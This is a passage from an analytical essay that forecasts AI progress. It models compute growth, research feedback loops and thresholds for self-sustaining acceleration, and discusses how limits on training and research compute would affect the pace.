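The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans up to 2030, assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate, and has compute grow at its 2029–2030 pace after that. Compute growth continues almost unchanged until about 2028 and then slows. This slowdown delays the one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because most of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown, whereas AI reaches the easier ones before it.

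When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. When they let the gains from training compute shrink at larger scale, as the flattening in their data might suggest, the delays get much longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

The larger problem is that the time horizon began to grow faster in 2024 while compute growth did not speed up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that the companies gained about two years of ordinary progress without a faster rise in compute costs, and concludes that AI depends less on compute than people had believed. This breaks the constant relation between compute and the horizon that the forecast assumes. On METR's new tasks, the horizon has grown about 17-fold a year since 2024. If that is the new normal for fourfold compute growth,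 then with twofold compute growth the horizon would still grow about fourfold a year, faster than the old trend did with full compute growth. If the pace came from a one-off discovery, the old relation would return, and slower compute growth would again cause long delays.

### A forecast built from the loops

Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues instead let AI contribute to research and ask how strong its contribution must be for acceleration to sustain itself. They describe each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities of the links to get the strength of the whole loop.

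In the basic model, better software makes further discoveries easier or harder, and it also improves the AI that does part of the research. The sum of these two effects is the percentage by which the output of new improvements rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent. If the sum is above 1, software's growth rate keeps rising even without growth in outside inputs. If it is exactly 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate. If it is below 1, growth fades unless outside inputs keep growing.

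For their calibration, they rearrange this condition into a product of three numbers:

r × e × k > 1

As before, r is the returns to research and k is the number of index points gained per unit increase in the natural log of effective compute. Let e be the proportional rise in research effort from one extra index point. Suppose r is 1 and k is 6.5. A 1 percent gain in software efficiency then adds 0.065 index points. If each point adds about 15 percent to research effort, effort rises by 1 percent, which eventually brings another 1 percent gain in software efficiency. Each gain leads to another of the same size, so in this example the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is about 15 percent per point.

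There is almost no direct evidence on e. Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. They assume that AI had roughly no effect on engineering at the start and a fourfold effect at the end, or about 9 percent per point. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

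The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll asked about Mythos Preview, which an outside estimate put at about 161 points, so the gap from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearer 19 points than 16. That alone lowers the figure to about 7 percent. Staff are also only part of research effort. With the labour exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's model, fourfold labour raises research effort only about 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point over the original 16 points.

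But the gain per point has almost certainly risen over the two years, because AI helped research little before coding agents became reliable. The average would then be lower than the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 percent per point, each 1 percent gain in software efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56 percent, then another of about 0.32 percent, and so on. Including the original gain, the total is about 2.3 times the original, compared with about 1.45 times at 5 percent per point. A company can therefore progress much faster because of AI and still slow down when its budget stops growing.

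*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When it is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Higher research productivity can speed up progress without changing this number, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration shows up in the scores. How fast scores are rising is therefore weak evidence of how close the threshold is.

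### How the diagnosis moves the threshold

The 15 percent threshold assumes that r is 1 and k is 6.5, but the growth account of the 2024 speed-up gave different values. In its middle case, k is 4, and r appears to have risen from about 0.6 before April 2024 to 2.3 afterwards. With these values, the threshold falls from about 40 percent per index point to about 11 percent.

If r really rose, the reported gain of 9 percent per point is already close to the threshold. If the apparent rise comes from uncounted inputs, such as purchased data or a temporary surge in reinforcement learning compute, r is still about 0.6 and the gain would have to be more than four times as large to reach the threshold. Explaining the apparent rise in 2024 therefore matters almost as much for this forecast as measuring AI labour in 2026.

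A lucky discovery can also speed up progress without raising r. In the idea production equation, it raises the constant θ, which makes all research more productive for a time but doesn't change how fast ideas get harder to find, so the threshold stays the same. Distinguishing a lucky discovery from a rise in r requires several years of data on research effort afterward.

Even feedback above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues show how a "growth spurt" can end when AI improves only one part of model training. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Efficiency can at most double, because the other step still uses as much compute as before. Some methods, such as tuning software to a particular chip, also have a natural limit.

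An experiment by METR suggests that AI labour runs out of easy gains quickly. METR had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost with that of human work, which it estimated at about $2,500 per 1 percent of speed-up. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run on one well-studied task, so they give little guidance on research as a whole. Still, they show that a hundredfold increase in spending on agents need not produce a hundredfold increase in useful research.

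### Adding the revenue loop

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion applies only to the software loop. They also give a condition for acceleration that includes revenue, but leave calibrating it to future work. They assume that a company's chips and data grow in proportion to its revenue, in which case acceleration follows if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1.

A crude calculation shows how much the money could matter. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If all of that growth came from models improving by 14 index points a year, each point raised revenue by about 8 percent. The generous column below uses this figure and the 9 percent gain in research effort per point. The cautious column assumes that better models caused only half of the revenue growth, and it uses the 5 percent gain. Both columns take k as 6.5, r as 1 and the share of compute in research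 effort as two-thirds, and neither accounts for data.

| Channel | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI does more research | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Revenue pays for more training compute | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Revenue pays for more research compute | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.41 | 0.74 |

The total can be above or below 1, so the revenue loop could produce acceleration where the other feedback is too weak to do so alone. But it can't do this quickly, since new chips take a year or more to affect models. It also depends on chip makers supplying ever more chips without raising prices. Much revenue growth may also come from customers slowly adopting existing models. That growth would continue for a while after models stopped improving and then end.

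This kind of acceleration also depends on other people's willingness to pay. If customers see little benefit, or if local opposition stops new data centres, the revenue loop weakens even though the AI still improves its own software. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Full automation and the threshold on r

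Eth and Davidson consider a more extreme case, in which AI does all the software research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to software efficiency, so the product of e and k is 1 and Cunningham and colleagues' condition reduces to r > 1.

They illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher takes two months to write the two papers that double efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If instead each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about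 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real progress would hit a physical limit long before efficiency became infinite, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

The table shows what happens for three values of r if the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Days needed for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
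| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 days |

At an r of 0.7, progress slows from the first month, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under a year. With k at 4, that adds about 14 points to the index, as much as the index now gains in a year with more chips and money. So full automation can bring a year of rapid progress without new hardware, even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain that pace.

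The speed comes from a one-time jump in research labour. A company with enough chips to train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on those chips, and Eth and Davidson expect many millions as models grow. They guess that software would then double in efficiency every month or two, compared with about every six months in early 2025. After the jump, whether the pace rises or falls depends on r.

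The size of the jump in research labour is uncertain. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Experiments also need chips. In Greenblatt's model, cutting the doubling time from six months to one month would take about 26 times as much research labour if research compute stayed fixed. If research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, extra labour alone brings no speed-up.

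Training time also limits how fast progress can accelerate. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential. Pretraining now takes three months or more, so software can't double in efficiency every five days unless AI improves existing models without retraining them or companies make their training runs much shorter. Eth and Davidson think companies could use part of an efficiency gain to shorten training and the rest to increase a model's effective compute. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time.

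Forecasts reflect these doubts. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that full automation would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and might fit in ten. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 that asked about the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predictions) gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before the speed-up at Anthropic.

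### One speed-up, several futures

The index sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. The table shows how fast it would rise under different explanations of that speedup, using the growth account's middle case. "Outside inputs" are the chips, staff and data that a company adds with outside money. Halving their growth means, for example, that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling.

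| Cause of the speed-up | Points a year if outside inputs keep growing as now | Points a year if their growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| One-off discovery or shift of compute, now used up | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Faster growth of outside inputs | 15.5 | 7.8 |
| Lasting rise in returns to human research | 15.5 | 7.8 |
| AI labour, with constant feedback below 1 | 15.5 | 7.8, after a longer delay |
| AI labour, with feedback above 1 | Above 15.5 and rising | Lower at first, then rising |

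Three of the causes lead to the same long-run forecast. Below the threshold, AI labour only multiplies the growth from outside inputs, so if all those inputs grow half as fast, the rate of progress eventually halves too. Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule therefore holds in some cases that their assumptions exclude, though with a higher multiple than they measured on older data.

The forecasts differ most over whether the cause of the speed-up can run out and whether feedback can exceed 1. If a shift towards reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up, progress should slow soon, even with record budgets. If AI labour caused most of it, future progress may be faster than today's pace suggests, because each better model may raise the feedback further. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown but also described a speed-up as possible.

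The explanations for the speed-up since late 2025 lead to equally different forecasts. If extra research compute explains much of Anthropic's gain, as Tadepalli argues, the company must keep raising compute ahead of its old trend to hold the new pace. If AI labour explains nearly all of the gain, a flat budget would slow the company less and later. Neither explanation would prove that feedback is above 1. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe their calibration as a first draft and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

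### What limits on compute would achieve

Governments and companies that want to slow AI down could limit the compute in a training run, the compute used for research, or both. How well these limits would work depends on what caused the speed-up. The next table uses the same middle case, with k at 4 and training compute growing fourfold each year. It assumes that research staff and research compute both triple each year, and that compute makes up two-thirds of research effort.

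| Limit | Points a year at the pace before April 2024 | Points a year now, if returns to research rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Training compute stops growing | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| Research compute stops growing | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Both stop growing | 0.9 | 3.3 |

Before 2024, a limit on training compute would have removed two-thirds of progress, and a limit on research compute only about a fifth. With higher returns to research, a limit on research compute would remove slightly more than a limit on training compute. These are long-run rates, and a limit on research compute would take longer to have its full effect because companies could still use methods they had already found.

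If heavier reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the rule would have to count compute used in post-training as well as pretraining. Otherwise, a company could stay under the limit by pretraining a smaller model and using the saved compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI made a similar shift with GPT-5 for commercial reasons.

AI labour makes limits on both training compute and research compute less effective. A limit on training compute doesn't stop a company from running more AI researchers, who can look for ways to get more out of each permitted run. A limit on research compute works better because AI researchers and their experiments use the same chips, but a better model does more research on the same number of chips. Above the threshold, neither limit would stop progress from speeding up unless experiments are a hard bottleneck. Anthropic expects that once AI can build its own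 successors, available compute and the discovery of more efficient methods will determine how fast progress goes.

Limits on training compute might also slow progress more than the table suggests. If new methods pay off only at larger scale, a company with fixed training compute would soon run out of gains from better methods. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such methods because growing compute gave them reason to look for them. Under a lasting limit, they would look for methods that work well in smaller runs, as university laboratories already do.

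Eth and Davidson warn that rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute would also go out of date. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If software efficiency doubles each year, a company can train an equally capable model a year later with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency grows 12-fold, it needs only about 8 × 10^24. Both amounts are below the threshold, so the law would miss models it was meant to cover. Eth and Davidson therefore propose that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. Companies could also commit to keeping progress below some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, until they have strong security, monitoring of their AI systems and outside oversight.

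Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It considers a pause by one company much less useful, and warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The amount of compute a company uses for research would probably be even harder to check, because the company can use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or run AI systems that do research, and can switch between these uses without any visible change to the building.
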